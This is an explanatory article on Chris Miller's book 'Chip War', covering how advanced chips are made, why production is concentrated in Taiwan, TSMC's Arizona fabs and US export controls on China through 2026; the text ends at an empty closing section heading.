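# Chris Miller on "Chip War" and semiconductor geopolitics: the 2022 ChinaTalk interview and its argument

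## The interview, the book, and how a chip is made

A chip, also called a semiconductor or an integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon with many tiny switches, called transistors, that compute or store data. Phones, cars, missiles and the data centres used for artificial intelligence all run on chips, and only a few companies in a few countries can make the best ones. *Chip War: The Fight for the World's Most Critical Technology*, a 2022 book by the American historian Chris Miller, explains how this happened and why governments now fight over the technology. Around that time, Miller discussed chips with Jordan Schneider, the host of ChinaTalk, a podcast and newsletter on China, technology and US-China relations.

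### Schneider, Miller and ChinaTalk

Schneider had previously worked at the Chinese video company Kwai, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the political-risk consultancy Eurasia Group. In October 2022 he worked at the Rhodium Group, a research firm, and he went full time on ChinaTalk in 2023. In ChinaTalk's *2021 Year in Review* (2021), he put its audience at about 10,000 downloads a show and said regular listeners ranged from former Trump appointees to left-wing students.

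Miller teaches at the Fletcher School, Tufts University's school of international affairs. He studied Russia before he wrote about chips, and his earlier books cover Gorbachev's attempt to save the Soviet economy, economic policy under Putin, and Russia's repeated turns towards East Asia. In *Are Microchips the New Oil*, he told the investment firm William Blair that he had set out to write about technology and military power in general. He was puzzled that the Soviet Union could build atomic weapons and send people into space, yet failed at other kinds of military technology. Much of the answer lay in computing. In the book he describes a Soviet policy of copying American chips, which left Soviet factories working on designs that their American rivals had already surpassed.

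Miller also advises semiconductor start-ups and technology investors, works with the consultancy Greenmantle and sits on a geopolitics council at McKinsey, according to the biography that the chip designer Arm published with its interview of him. These ties are relevant to his views on policy, but his historical claims depend on other evidence.

Schneider and Miller had worked together before *Chip War*. In 2021 they and the writer Danny Crichton published "Labs over Fabs" (a fab is a chip factory), a three-part series on rebuilding the American chip industry through research funding, talent and open-source technology. That September Miller came on the podcast to discuss his book about Russia in Asia.

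No interview with Miller about *Chip War* appears in ChinaTalk's episode lists for 2022, so the title, date, length and topics of any such episode remain unknown. The only episode from that year that names him as a guest is Schneider's *Emergency Pod* (2022), which runs 45 minutes. Miller and Schneider recorded it on 26 February, two days after Russia invaded Ukraine, during a fundraising weekend in which Schneider made seven shows. They discussed Putin's motives, sanctions and the technology trade between Russia and China. The episode's full title ends with "Chips", but the book came out seven months later. Miller was not a guest on "US-China Chip War", an episode of 27 October 2022. ChinaTalk's show notes list its guests as Reva Goujon, Jay Goldberg, Doug O'Laughlin and Martin Chorzempa, and its subject as that month's new US export controls. Miller makes his argument in the book and in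 the many interviews he gave elsewhere.

### The book and its reception

Scribner published *Chip War* on 4 October 2022, three days before the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China.

Miller argues that economic and military power now depends on computing power, and therefore on the ability to make or buy advanced chips. The United States pulled ahead of the Soviet Union partly because its companies could make millions of reliable chips for civilian buyers as well as for the Pentagon. As companies sought lower costs and smaller transistors, the work spread across specialised firms in America, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the Netherlands, and several of these firms have no real substitute. China depends on that network for its chips, and almost everyone depends on Taiwan, which China claims.

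Reviewers and interviewers compared semiconductors to oil. Michael Klein opened EconoFact's *Are Semiconductors the New Oil?* (2022) by quoting the economist Larry Summers, who wrote that semiconductors may be to this century what oil was to the last. Miller uses the comparison too, but mainly to show where it fails. Many countries sell oil, and in his introduction he contrasts the OPEC cartel, which controls roughly 40 percent of world oil output, with the Dutch firm ASML, which builds all the machines that print the most advanced chips.

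The book sold well and was warmly reviewed. Its prizes include the *Financial Times* Business Book of the Year for 2022 and the top medal in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Arthur Ross Book Award* (2023). Publishers Weekly's *Chip War* review called it an insightful history, and the reviewer in Prospect's *The world that semiconductors made* (2022) found it as enjoyable as a thriller. In a single sentence in ChinaTalk's *A Year in Books*, Schneider said he most liked the historical chapters and the comparison of countries that understood chips early, such as Taiwan and Japan, with a Soviet Union that fell behind. Rahul Varman, writing in the socialist magazine *Monthly Review* in 2023, treated the book as a case study in capitalism.

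The use of chips in precision weapons does not establish the military importance of the newest chips, which come from Taiwan. In Noahpinion's *Three books about the technology wars*, the economics writer Noah Smith most admired Miller's attention to why chips matter strategically, which Smith explains mainly through precision weapons, such as the guided rockets Ukraine fires at Russian forces and the missiles China is building for a possible war over Taiwan. Peter Tasker makes a similar connection in *Political tech*, his review for the *Mekong Review*. These weapons do need chips, but most guided weapons in service use old, fairly simple ones that factories in many countries, including China, can produce. The military case for the newest chips depends on heavier computing, such as intelligence analysis, weapons design and AI. Miller makes that case as well, and his argument relies on it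 more than on the missiles.

### From a design to a finished chip

Following one chip, Nvidia's H100, through production makes it easier to see why so few firms can do this work. Nvidia announced this AI processor in March 2022, and for the next two years it was the chip most developers of large AI models wanted. It has 80 billion transistors on a piece of silicon a little under three centimetres on each side.

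**Design.** Nvidia, in California, is a "fabless" company, meaning it designs chips but owns no factory. Its engineers describe in code what the processor should do. Electronic design automation software turns that code into a map of transistors and wires and checks it for faults before manufacturing begins. No team could lay out 80 billion transistors by hand. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens EDA dominate the market for this software. All three are American businesses, though Siemens EDA has a German owner. Many designers also license ready-made blocks of circuitry, most often from Arm in Britain.

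**Wafers and masks.** The physical chip starts as part of a wafer, a polished disc of extremely pure silicon 30 centimetres across. Two Japanese companies, Shin-Etsu and Sumco, supply about half the world's wafers. The design, which the software has split into dozens of layers, goes onto a set of masks. Each mask is a plate that carries the pattern for one layer and works roughly like a stencil.

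**Lithography.** Nvidia sends the H100 design to Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), the largest of the foundries, which make chips that other companies design. TSMC covers the wafer with a thin film of material, then coats the film with photoresist, a chemical that changes where light strikes it. Japanese firms make most of the world's photoresist. A lithography machine then shines light onto the mask and projects a shrunken image of its pattern onto the wafer.

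Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. Older machines use deep ultraviolet light, at wavelengths of 193 nanometres or more (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre), and Nikon and Canon of Japan build some of them. The H100's finest layers require extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), at 13.5 nanometres, and only ASML sells machines that produce it. In each machine, a laser hits about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second, turning them into a plasma that emits the light. Glass would absorb EUV, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which the German optics firm Zeiss polishes to within a fraction of a nanometre.

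A developer fluid washes away part of the photoresist and leaves the pattern. In an etching machine, reactive gas then removes the film wherever the resist no longer protects it. Other machines implant atoms that change how the silicon conducts, fill trenches with metal, or grind the surface flat for the next layer. Lam Research and Applied Materials in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan are the big suppliers of this equipment. KLA, also in California, leads in instruments that detect defects.

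TSMC repeats this cycle of coating, printing and etching until it has built every layer, which takes about three months and more than a thousand steps. If a chip goes through 1,000 steps and each step succeeds 99.9 percent of the time, about 37 percent of chips survive (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If each step succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, about 90 percent survive. Real defects don't follow this calculation exactly, but small differences in reliability do compound over so many steps, which is why a rival who buys the same machines still cannot match TSMC's output. TSMC's engineers have learned thousands of small adjustments by running the process at enormous volume.

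It is also why fabs cost so much. Miller told the investment firm Sixth Street, in *Chris Miller, Author of Chip War*, that a new advanced fab can cost $25 billion, arguably making it the most expensive kind of factory ever built. Robert Noyce, a co-inventor of the integrated circuit, bought lenses for his first lithography equipment at a local camera shop.

The last step is packaging, in which companies test the chips, cut them out of the wafer and mount them in housings with electrical connections. For decades the industry treated this as low-value work and sent it to places with low wages. Specialists such as ASE in Taiwan, Amkor in the United States (with most of its plants in Asia) and JCET in China still do much of it. AI processors have made packaging harder because they need data delivered quickly. For the H100, TSMC mounts the processor beside stacks of high-bandwidth memory on a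 slice of silicon dense with wiring. The memory for the first H100s came from SK Hynix in South Korea.

At least six countries have contributed to the chip by the time it leaves Taiwan, most of them through firms that Nvidia never deals with directly. Miller said in Analyse Asia's *The Rise of Asia from the Semiconductors' POV with Chris Miller* that "no country can do it alone" and that none comes close. This includes the United States, despite its strength in design and machinery. *Semiconductors and Geopolitics with Chip War Author Dr. Chris Miller*, a podcast from the Washington think tank CSIS, presents this as his answer to politicians who promise to bring the whole industry home.

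### Logic, memory and nodes

The H100 and the memory beside it come from two different industries. Logic chips carry out calculations. They include the processors in laptops and phones and the graphics processors, such as the H100, that now do most AI work. Memory chips hold data, either only while the power is on (DRAM, the type inside high-bandwidth memory) or even when it is off (flash). One company's DRAM is largely interchangeable with another's, so memory firms compete on price and volume, and they usually design and manufacture their own products. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of the world's DRAM. Logic chips are designed for specific tasks, which leaves room for the split between fabless designers and foundries.

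Claims about Taiwan's dominance are often careless about which chips they mean. Miller's book is precise. In a sentence that an interviewer read back to him in Carnegie Council's *Chip War*, it says TSMC "builds almost all the world's most advanced processor chips." That covers only advanced logic chips and leaves out memory, where South Korea leads.

"Advanced" refers to a chip's node, or generation of manufacturing technology. Companies name nodes in nanometres, and a smaller number means a newer generation. The number once roughly matched the length of a transistor's gate, the part that switches it on and off. It is now a marketing label, and neighbouring gates on a "3-nanometre" chip sit more than 40 nanometres apart. Newer nodes still fit more transistors into the same area, and each transistor uses less electricity. TSMC makes the H100 on a node in its 5-nanometre family. TSMC and Samsung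 both began making 3-nanometre chips in 2022, and TSMC reached volume production at 2 nanometres in late 2025.

Older generations of chips stay in production. Cars, washing machines, power supplies and most weapons use mature nodes, which the US CHIPS Act of 2022 defines as 28 nanometres and older for logic chips. A fab that has paid off its machines can keep selling these chips at a profit for decades, and dozens of companies around the world do. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel make chips at the leading edge, and for most of the past decade Intel made advanced chips almost entirely for itself. A designer such as Nvidia that wants the newest node therefore has very little choice of manufacturer.

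## How chipmaking became concentrated in Taiwan

Early chipmakers did almost everything themselves. Miller said in a 2022 talk at UCLA that Texas Instruments made its own wafers, purified its own chemicals and designed its own machines. He attributes the change since then mostly to scale. Companies that sold the most chips could afford the next factory, and factories became so expensive that few competitors could keep up.

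### Missiles, calculators and Soviet copies

Engineers at Texas Instruments and at Fairchild Semiconductor, a young Californian company, invented the chip separately in 1958 and 1959. Computers then filled rooms, but a missile's computer had to fit in its nose. Miller told William Blair that the first large order for chips was for the computer that guided the Apollo spacecraft to the moon, and the second was for the Minuteman II nuclear missile. The Pentagon bought nearly all the chips made at the start.

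Robert Noyce, who co-founded Fairchild and later Intel, took military orders but didn't want to depend on them. Miller said on Analyse Asia that military buyers interfered in the design of Noyce's products and, although they paid well for small batches, would never need millions of chips. Civilian buyers would need millions, at lower prices. By the late 1960s most chips went into corporate computers. Pocket calculators followed, which Miller compared to the iPhone on Lux Capital's 2022 podcast *There's always been a global race to develop chip technology*. Japanese companies largely invented and assembled the calculators, using American companies' chips.

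The Soviet Union also had a military customer, excellent physicists and plenty of state money, so none of these can explain the American lead. In 1962 Nikita Khrushchev met two American engineers who had defected and were helping to plan a Soviet version of Silicon Valley. The Soviets built it in Zelenograd, a closed suburb of Moscow, where scientists copied chips that agents had smuggled out of California, according to Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US*.

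Miller told William Blair that the copies worked but arrived five to ten years late. The number of transistors on a chip was doubling about every two years, a trend known as Moore's law, so copying at that delay could go on for decades without closing the gap. A chip five years out of date has about a sixth as many transistors as the newest one, and a chip ten years out of date has about one thirty-second.

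On Analyse Asia, Miller attributed the Soviet chip industry's trouble not only to copying but also to the lack of a large civilian market and the failure to send assembly work to places with lower wages. Soviet factories sold to their own military and a few allied ones, so they never had the volume to bring costs down. Their isolation was only partly a Soviet choice, because Western governments restricted sales of computers and chipmaking equipment to the Eastern bloc. Japan also started with American technology, but it caught up, and its companies could buy the best foreign machines and sell worldwide. This suggests that isolation did more damage to the Soviet industry than copying did.

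### Assembly moves to Asia, and Japan takes the memory market

American companies began moving chip assembly to Asia early. The first overseas plant opened in Hong Kong in 1963, when workers still attached a chip's wires by hand, Miller told Carnegie Council (2023). Taiwan's government wanted these jobs. Morris Chang, a Texas Instruments executive, urged the company to consider Taiwan and visited in 1968, and the company chose it for a plant. By the 1980s Taiwan had thousands of people with experience in the industry and close ties to Taiwanese and Chinese engineers who had studied and worked in America. Malaysia and the Philippines also assembled chips but never became leading manufacturers, so assembly alone can't explain why Taiwan did.

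Japan was the first Asian country to beat American companies at making the chips themselves, in this case DRAM memory chips. These were largely interchangeable, and everyone knew roughly what the next generation would look like, so success depended on making it a few months earlier, with fewer defects and at lower cost. Japanese companies treated this as a manufacturing problem, Miller said on Analyse Asia, and their quality was far better. They could also borrow cheaply from banks they had close ties with, while American companies faced the high interest rates of the early 1980s.

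Japanese firms won the DRAM market but made little money from it. Their managers pursued market share, built too many factories and ended up competing with one another. Intel, which Noyce had co-founded to make DRAM, left the business under Andy Grove and turned to microprocessors, the logic chips that run personal computers.

Washington tried to help American chipmakers by threatening tariffs until Japan agreed to limit its chip exports, but the limits raised DRAM prices and mostly benefited South Korean producers. American companies also passed technology to Samsung because they worried that Japanese suppliers might collude. Samsung had cheap loans at home and a research office in Silicon Valley, and it overtook its Japanese rivals in the 1990s, when a financial crisis forced those rivals to start caring about profit.

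Leadership in memory chips passed from America to Japan to South Korea in about twenty years. A large lead and many factories did not protect a country's position for long. Taiwan's position in logic chips has lasted longer, partly because of how TSMC deals with its customers.

### Morris Chang's foundry

Chang grew up in China and left as the Communists took power. He spent nearly three decades at Texas Instruments, which passed him over for chief executive. Taiwan's government then offered him what Miller called on Analyse Asia "essentially a blank check" to build a chip industry, and he founded TSMC in 1987.

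Miller told Chau in an *Oxford Political Review* interview, *The World Would be Plunged into a Manufacturing Crisis Unseen Since 1929*, that almost three quarters of TSMC's starting capital came from Taiwan's government or from Taiwanese businessmen whom the government had pressed to invest. The Dutch company Philips licensed the production technology to TSMC.

TSMC would make chips for other companies and design none of its own. In 1987, few companies only designed chips, and those that did had to rent spare time in the factories of companies that also designed them. The factory owner put its own products first, provided poor service, and might steal the design. Chang bet that a factory with no products of its own would lead people to start new design companies, and it did. Later, established chipmakers sold their factories and became TSMC's customers too.

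The arrangement suits a business in which the factory is the main expense. Miller told Carnegie Council that an advanced fab costs around $20 billion, twice the price of an aircraft carrier, and stays at the cutting edge for only a couple of years. Suppose two companies each build one and write off the cost over five years, at $4 billion a year. One has enough customers for 600,000 wafers a year and the other for 150,000. Each wafer holds 100 chips, and the busier company gets more of them to work because it has had more practice.

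| | Larger producer | Smaller producer |
|---|---|---|
| Wafers a year | 600,000 | 150,000 |
| Fab cost per wafer | about $6,700 | about $26,700 |
| Working chips per wafer | 80 | 50 |
| Fab cost per working chip | about $83 | about $533 |

Lower volume alone makes the smaller company's wafers four times as expensive. When the difference in yield, the share of chips that work, is included, each working chip costs more than six times as much. The yields are invented, and the calculation leaves out wages, materials and electricity. It also somewhat exaggerates the cost gap, because a company with few customers would build a smaller fab. But developing a new node costs about the same however many wafers the company later sells.

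A foundry can pool orders from dozens of designers, and large customers such as Apple give it enough reliable income to build the next fab. Intel might have had some of this business. Miller told Carnegie Council that Steve Jobs asked Intel to make the chip for Apple's planned phone, but Intel's chief executive expected low volumes and mediocre margins.

Customers also find it harder to switch logic chipmakers than DRAM suppliers, because engineers design a logic chip around one manufacturer's process and must redo much of the work to move it. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said in the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that choosing a chipmaker and reaching full production takes about five years from the first test chips.

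All this better explains why one company might pull ahead than why that company is in Taiwan. Miller told Carnegie Council that machines make up about 70 percent of a fab's lifetime cost, and they cost the same everywhere, so cheap labour is not the main reason. He gives more weight to favourable taxes and to companies willing to spend heavily on factories when American investors preferred chip design, which was about as profitable and needed far less money. Chance also mattered, since Chang would probably have stayed in Dallas if Texas Instruments had made him chief executive.

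### What "90 percent" counts

Miller's best-known statistic compares Taiwan with Saudi Arabia. He told William Blair that the Saudis produce 10 to 15 percent of the world's oil, while Taiwan produces 90 percent of the most advanced semiconductors. He concluded that chips are "even more politically influential than oil".

Saudi Arabia's percentage is a share of all oil, while Taiwan's is a share of advanced processors alone, a small and valuable class of chips. Counting chips of every kind, Miller estimates that Taiwan makes over a third of the computing power the world adds each year. The comparison does hold for how hard each supplier is to replace. A refinery that loses Saudi oil can buy from someone else, at a price, but Apple would need years of redesign to buy its processor from anyone except TSMC.

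The 90 percent figure matches a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade body. They estimated that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 percent of the world's factory capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the other 8 percent. This category excluded Intel's 10-nanometre chips, although they were about as dense as TSMC's 7-nanometre ones. In 2024 the same two organisations estimated that Taiwan's share was 69 percent in 2022, the year *Chip War* came out, and South Korea's was 31 percent. By that measure, Miller's figure was already too high when he was giving interviews.

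It is also too high for 2026 if "advanced" still means anything below 10 nanometres, since TSMC and Intel now both make such chips in Arizona. But Taiwan still dominates production at the newest nodes. TSMC makes all of its 3-nanometre and 2-nanometre chips there, and they accounted for a third of its wafer revenue in the second quarter of 2026. Samsung and Intel make competing chips but have far fewer outside customers for them.

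### A war over Taiwan

Miller told William Blair that if the world lost Taiwan's chips, smartphone production would fall close to zero, and factories would make far fewer cars and dishwashers, which use simpler Taiwanese chips. He expected the worst fall in world manufacturing since the Great Depression. He told Chau that the damage would be in the trillions of dollars, and said on Lux Capital's podcast that replacing the lost capacity would take a decade.

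These are Miller's informed judgements, not the output of a model. In 2024, Bloomberg Economics modelled a war over Taiwan and estimated that it would cost about $10 trillion, or a tenth of world output. That total includes losses from the collapse of trade with China as well as from the missing chips. The two are hard to separate because Chinese factories assemble most of the phones and computers that contain Taiwanese processors.

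Some people in Taiwan see protection in this. They call it the silicon shield, and Miller traces the idea to the 1970s, when the United States was pulling forces out of Asia and preparing to recognise the government in Beijing. As he told it on Lux Capital's podcast, Taiwanese officials doubted that Washington would defend Taiwan but were sure it would defend Texas Instruments, so they wanted a Texas Instruments plant on the island. The modern argument has four steps:

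1. China and the United States both depend on Taiwan's chips and could not replace them for years.
2. A war would stop production, whoever won it.
3. Leaders in Beijing would therefore hold back, or leaders in Washington would intervene to protect the supply.
4. So Taiwan's chip industry makes an attack less likely.

China and other countries depend on Taiwan's fabs, though US export controls have made China less dependent. It already can't buy the best chips, so it has less to lose if the fabs stop. A war would very likely halt production, because TSMC relies on foreign machines, software and chemicals, and an occupying army could not run its fabs for long without them.

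It is much less certain that economic loss would lead to political restraint. Miller told Chau he was "far from confident" that it would, and pointed to Germany, which had counted on its energy trade with Russia to keep Russia peaceful. That example shows that trade can fail to prevent a war, but not that it never deters one. A shield could be worth having even if it only made Beijing hesitate.

Miller also argues that America cares about Taiwan for more than its chips. He told Chau that the United States helped defend the island in the crisis of 1958, long before Taiwan had a chip industry. That history is less reassuring than he suggests, because the formal defence treaty ended in 1980 and American law now provides for arms sales but doesn't require the United States to fight. Dependence on the fabs could even make Washington more cautious. On Lux Capital's podcast, Miller worried less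 about a full invasion than about a partial blockade or the seizure of a small outlying island. An American president might decide that defending such an island was not worth risking the world's electronics supply.

### Arizona

Governments have tried to reduce this concentration by paying companies to build fabs elsewhere. The US CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion for manufacturing subsidies and gave companies a 25 percent tax credit for building and equipping fabs, which Congress later raised to 35 percent. TSMC's grant was $6.6 billion. Miller told Chau that the law would bring more chipmaking to America but "not a dramatic shift in the geography of chip manufacturing".

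In December 2022 TSMC planned to spend about $40 billion on two fabs in Phoenix, the first making 4-nanometre chips from 2024 and the second making 3-nanometre chips from 2026 (TSMC, 2022). The first has been in volume production since late 2024, with yields comparable to those in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona*. TSMC delayed production at the second to 2028, then moved it up to the second half of 2027 as American customers asked for more chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026).

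The plan has since grown to $265 billion. Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten fabs, two advanced packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC broke ground on the fifth fab on 4 December 2026 but has not said when production will start there, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026). President Trump told the crowd in Phoenix that the investment had reached $365 billion, but the company confirmed that it was still $265 billion, according to Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026).

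It is hard to say how much of this the CHIPS Act caused. The grant equals about 2.5 percent of the planned spending, though the tax credit is worth far more. The Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026) attributes the latest $100 billion to a January 2026 trade and investment deal with Taiwan. Wei thanked the government and cited demand from American customers. He told analysts he had no firm schedule for the money, because the pace would depend on the market.

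TSMC was producing wafers for Nvidia's Blackwell AI processors in Phoenix by October 2025 (Marquez, *TSMC Arizona now produces Nvidia's next-gen Blackwell chips for AI, supercomputers*, 2025). It still did its advanced packaging in Taiwan, so an American-made AI chip still depended on the island. The Phoenix site also supplies Apple with 100 million chips in a year (AppleInsider, *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year*, 2026). If a wafer yields about 500 phone-sized chips, Apple's orders require about 200,000 wafers a year, or fewer if many of the chips are smaller. That is real production, but counting only Apple's orders, the site's output is closer to that of the smaller producer in the table than to that of the larger one.

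Making chips abroad costs TSMC more, though less than critics feared. In July 2026 the company expected its overseas fabs, which include plants in Japan, to lower its gross margin by 2 to 3 percentage points at first and by 3 to 4 points later. On that quarter's revenue of $40.2 billion, 2 to 3 points is roughly $0.8 billion to $1.2 billion. TSMC's margin was still 67.7 percent, and the first Arizona fab was contributing to profits, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). The extra cost is limited partly because machines make up a large share of a fab's cost. If machines are 70 percent of the total and cost the same in Arizona, while everything else costs twice as much, the whole fab costs 30 percent more.

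Arizona will have around 30 percent of TSMC's capacity at 2 nanometres and beyond once the company has built everything it has announced there, according to the City of Phoenix. Most of the rest will be in Taiwan, where TSMC is building 13 more advanced fabs and packaging plants.

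## How control of a few suppliers becomes leverage over China

TSMC cannot run its fabs without foreign machines, software and chemicals. A government that can stop those sales can influence which companies TSMC serves, and since 2020 the United States has used that power against Chinese companies.

### What makes a supplier a chokepoint

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that only a few suppliers can perform, and buyers cannot quickly replace them. A government can use a chokepoint as leverage only if it can also command the seller, directly or through an ally. Four parts of the chip industry meet these conditions to different degrees.

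| Step | Main sellers | How soon could China replace them? | Who can stop sales? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence, Siemens EDA | Slowly for the newest nodes | United States |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Not yet, after years of trying | Netherlands, under American pressure |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | Soonest in etching and deposition (adding thin films) | United States and Japan together |
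| Photoresist and other chemicals | Several Japanese firms | Years for the best photoresist, less for simpler chemicals | Japan |

In May 2025 the US Commerce Department told the three main suppliers of chip-design software to stop selling to China without a licence, then withdrew the order in early July as part of a trade deal. Six weeks was too short to do much damage, because old copies of the software keep running and designers mainly need new versions when they move to a new process node.

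In 2019 Japan tightened exports of photoresist and two other chip and display materials to South Korea during a dispute over wartime forced labour. Samsung and SK Hynix kept their fabs running, partly by finding other suppliers and partly because Japan still approved some shipments. A complete ban on China would do more damage, but the episode suggests that chemicals are a weaker chokepoint than machines. Restricting most machines requires coordination among supplier countries, because if only the American companies stop selling etching tools, Japan's Tokyo Electron can take the orders.

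ASML is the only company that sells EUV machines, and it has never delivered one to China because the Dutch government has withheld a licence since 2019. The United States also has leverage over ASML because the company builds its EUV light sources in San Diego.

### How an EUV machine works

Even air absorbs EUV light, so the machine works in a vacuum, and it has to aim the light to within about a nanometre.

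1. The laser hits each tin droplet, about a third as wide as a human hair, twice. A weak pulse flattens it into a disc, and a much stronger one turns the disc into a plasma about 40 times as hot as the surface of the Sun.
2. A curved mirror collects the light. It carries dozens of alternating layers of molybdenum and silicon, spaced so that the faint reflections from each layer reinforce one another. Hydrogen gas flows past to keep tin off the surface.
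3. More mirrors direct the light onto the mask, which is also a mirror, with the chip's pattern laid over it in a material that absorbs EUV.
4. A last set of mirrors shrinks the pattern to a quarter of its size and projects it onto the wafer. The wafer and mask move in opposite directions during each exposure, and sensors keep them aligned.

Each mirror reflects about 70 percent of the light, so about 2 percent remains after 11 reflections. For years ASML's light sources were too weak to print enough wafers an hour to justify the machine's price.

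Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines can print finer lines than deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines because their light has a shorter wavelength. The narrowest line a machine can print is roughly *k* × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k* depends on the process but cannot go below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines because they put water between the lens and the wafer, have a wavelength of 193 nanometres and an aperture of 1.35. If *k* is 0.3, they print lines about 43 nanometres wide, while a standard EUV machine, with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and an aperture of 0.33, prints lines about 12 nanometres wide.

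Even a rival that knows how EUV lithography machines work would struggle to copy or obtain one. Miller said in Noahpinion's *Chris Miller, historian and author of "Chip War"* that ASML needed three decades to develop EUV, working closely with TSMC and Intel, and that reliability would be the hardest part to copy. The machine has hundreds of thousands of components. If 100,000 of them each failed once a year, something would break about every five minutes. He put the chance of smuggling a machine at close to zero, since ASML makes only dozens of its advanced machines a year, each takes several aircraft to transport, and ASML staff help run them.

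Chinese toolmakers also lack customers that make the most advanced chips. Miller told the hosts of Bloomberg's Odd Lots podcast in October 2022 that toolmakers improve their machines by working with TSMC, Intel and Samsung (Weisenthal and Alloway, 2022, *Transcript*). Chinese toolmakers work with less advanced fabs, so they learn less from each generation.

### Huawei and the foreign direct product rule

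Export controls ordinarily cover goods that leave the country imposing them, but a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer never passes through America. When the Commerce Department put the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on its Entity List in May 2019, American firms needed licences to supply Huawei, but TSMC could keep making Huawei's processors.

Washington closed that gap in 2020 with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. If TSMC etches a wafer on an American machine, such as one from Lam Research, it needs a US licence to sell the resulting chips to Huawei. If it refused to comply, it would risk losing machines, spare parts and software that it cannot get elsewhere. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September 2020, and Huawei's revenue fell by 29 percent in 2021.

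### The rules of 7 October 2022

Until then the controls had mostly covered the most advanced tools and particular companies, but the new ones covered the whole country's access to advanced computing. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security justified them by saying that China was using advanced chips to design nuclear and hypersonic weapons, speed up military decisions and watch its own citizens. The bureau did not limit the controls to military sales because, it argued, China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard for a seller to know where a chip would end up.

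A chip needed a licence only if it met both of two thresholds. One was a data transfer rate of at least 600 gigabytes a second to and from other chips (not counting ordinary memory). The other was a processing score of at least 4,800. The score is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100, the H100's predecessor, performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 4,992, and its links run at exactly 600 gigabytes a second. Nvidia could therefore slow the links and sell the slower chip in China without a licence.

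The rule also required licences for supplies to Chinese supercomputers, which it defined as systems of at least 100 petaflops (100 quadrillion calculations a second) at 64-bit precision, or 200 at 32-bit, within 41,600 cubic feet. It widened the range of foreign-made goods that needed a licence for supply to 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List.

For chipmaking, it restricted specific machines, mostly for deposition, and then restricted almost anything American that was going to an advanced fab. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) lists the fabs it had in mind:

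- those making logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, with the three-dimensional transistors used at those nodes;
- those making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating features) of 18 nanometres or less;
- those making flash memory with 128 layers or more.

Licence applications to supply Chinese-owned fabs faced a "presumption of denial", while officials would judge applications for foreign-owned fabs, such as Samsung's, case by case. Sellers also needed licences to supply parts to Chinese toolmakers.

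Miller told Weisenthal and Alloway that the limits on "US persons", meaning citizens, green card holders and American companies, surprised the industry most. He expected some engineers and executives to have to choose between their jobs and their American status. The rule requires US persons to get a licence to ship, help to ship or service equipment for advanced chip production in China, even if the equipment has no American content. This is narrower than a ban on employment, but it covers engineers who keep a fab's machines working, and companies quickly pulled American staff off such work.

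### Later changes to the tool rules

Under American rules alone, Dutch and Japanese suppliers could still sell some equipment to China. Japan restricted 23 categories of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands now requires licences for the more advanced immersion DUV machines, according to TrendForce's *USMCA Enters Annual Review*. Washington tightened its own rules that October. In December 2024 it added 24 types of tool and 140 companies to its restrictions, and applied the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made equipment, with exemptions for Japan and the Netherlands.

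ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* finds no substantive change to the rules on chipmaking tools after December 2024. In September 2025 the Commerce Department extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by those on the list, but it suspended that rule within weeks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it suspended until 10 January 2027. A new rule in November 2026 covers data centres, AI chips and the checks foundries make on designers, but Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no changes to the rules on chipmaking tools.

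Congress may go further with the MATCH Act, which would ban sales of immersion DUV machines and some etching tools anywhere in China, even for older chips, according to Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*. The bill would give allies 150 days to adopt equivalent rules before Washington imposed its own on their companies. It would also stop ASML and Tokyo Electron from servicing machines already in advanced Chinese fabs, which American companies are already barred from doing.

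A House committee approved the MATCH Act in April 2026 (AIP, *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026*, 2026). In late November its supporters hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a report on the Chinese news portal 凤凰网. China accounts for about 20 percent of ASML's sales this year. The Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026).

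### What Miller expected

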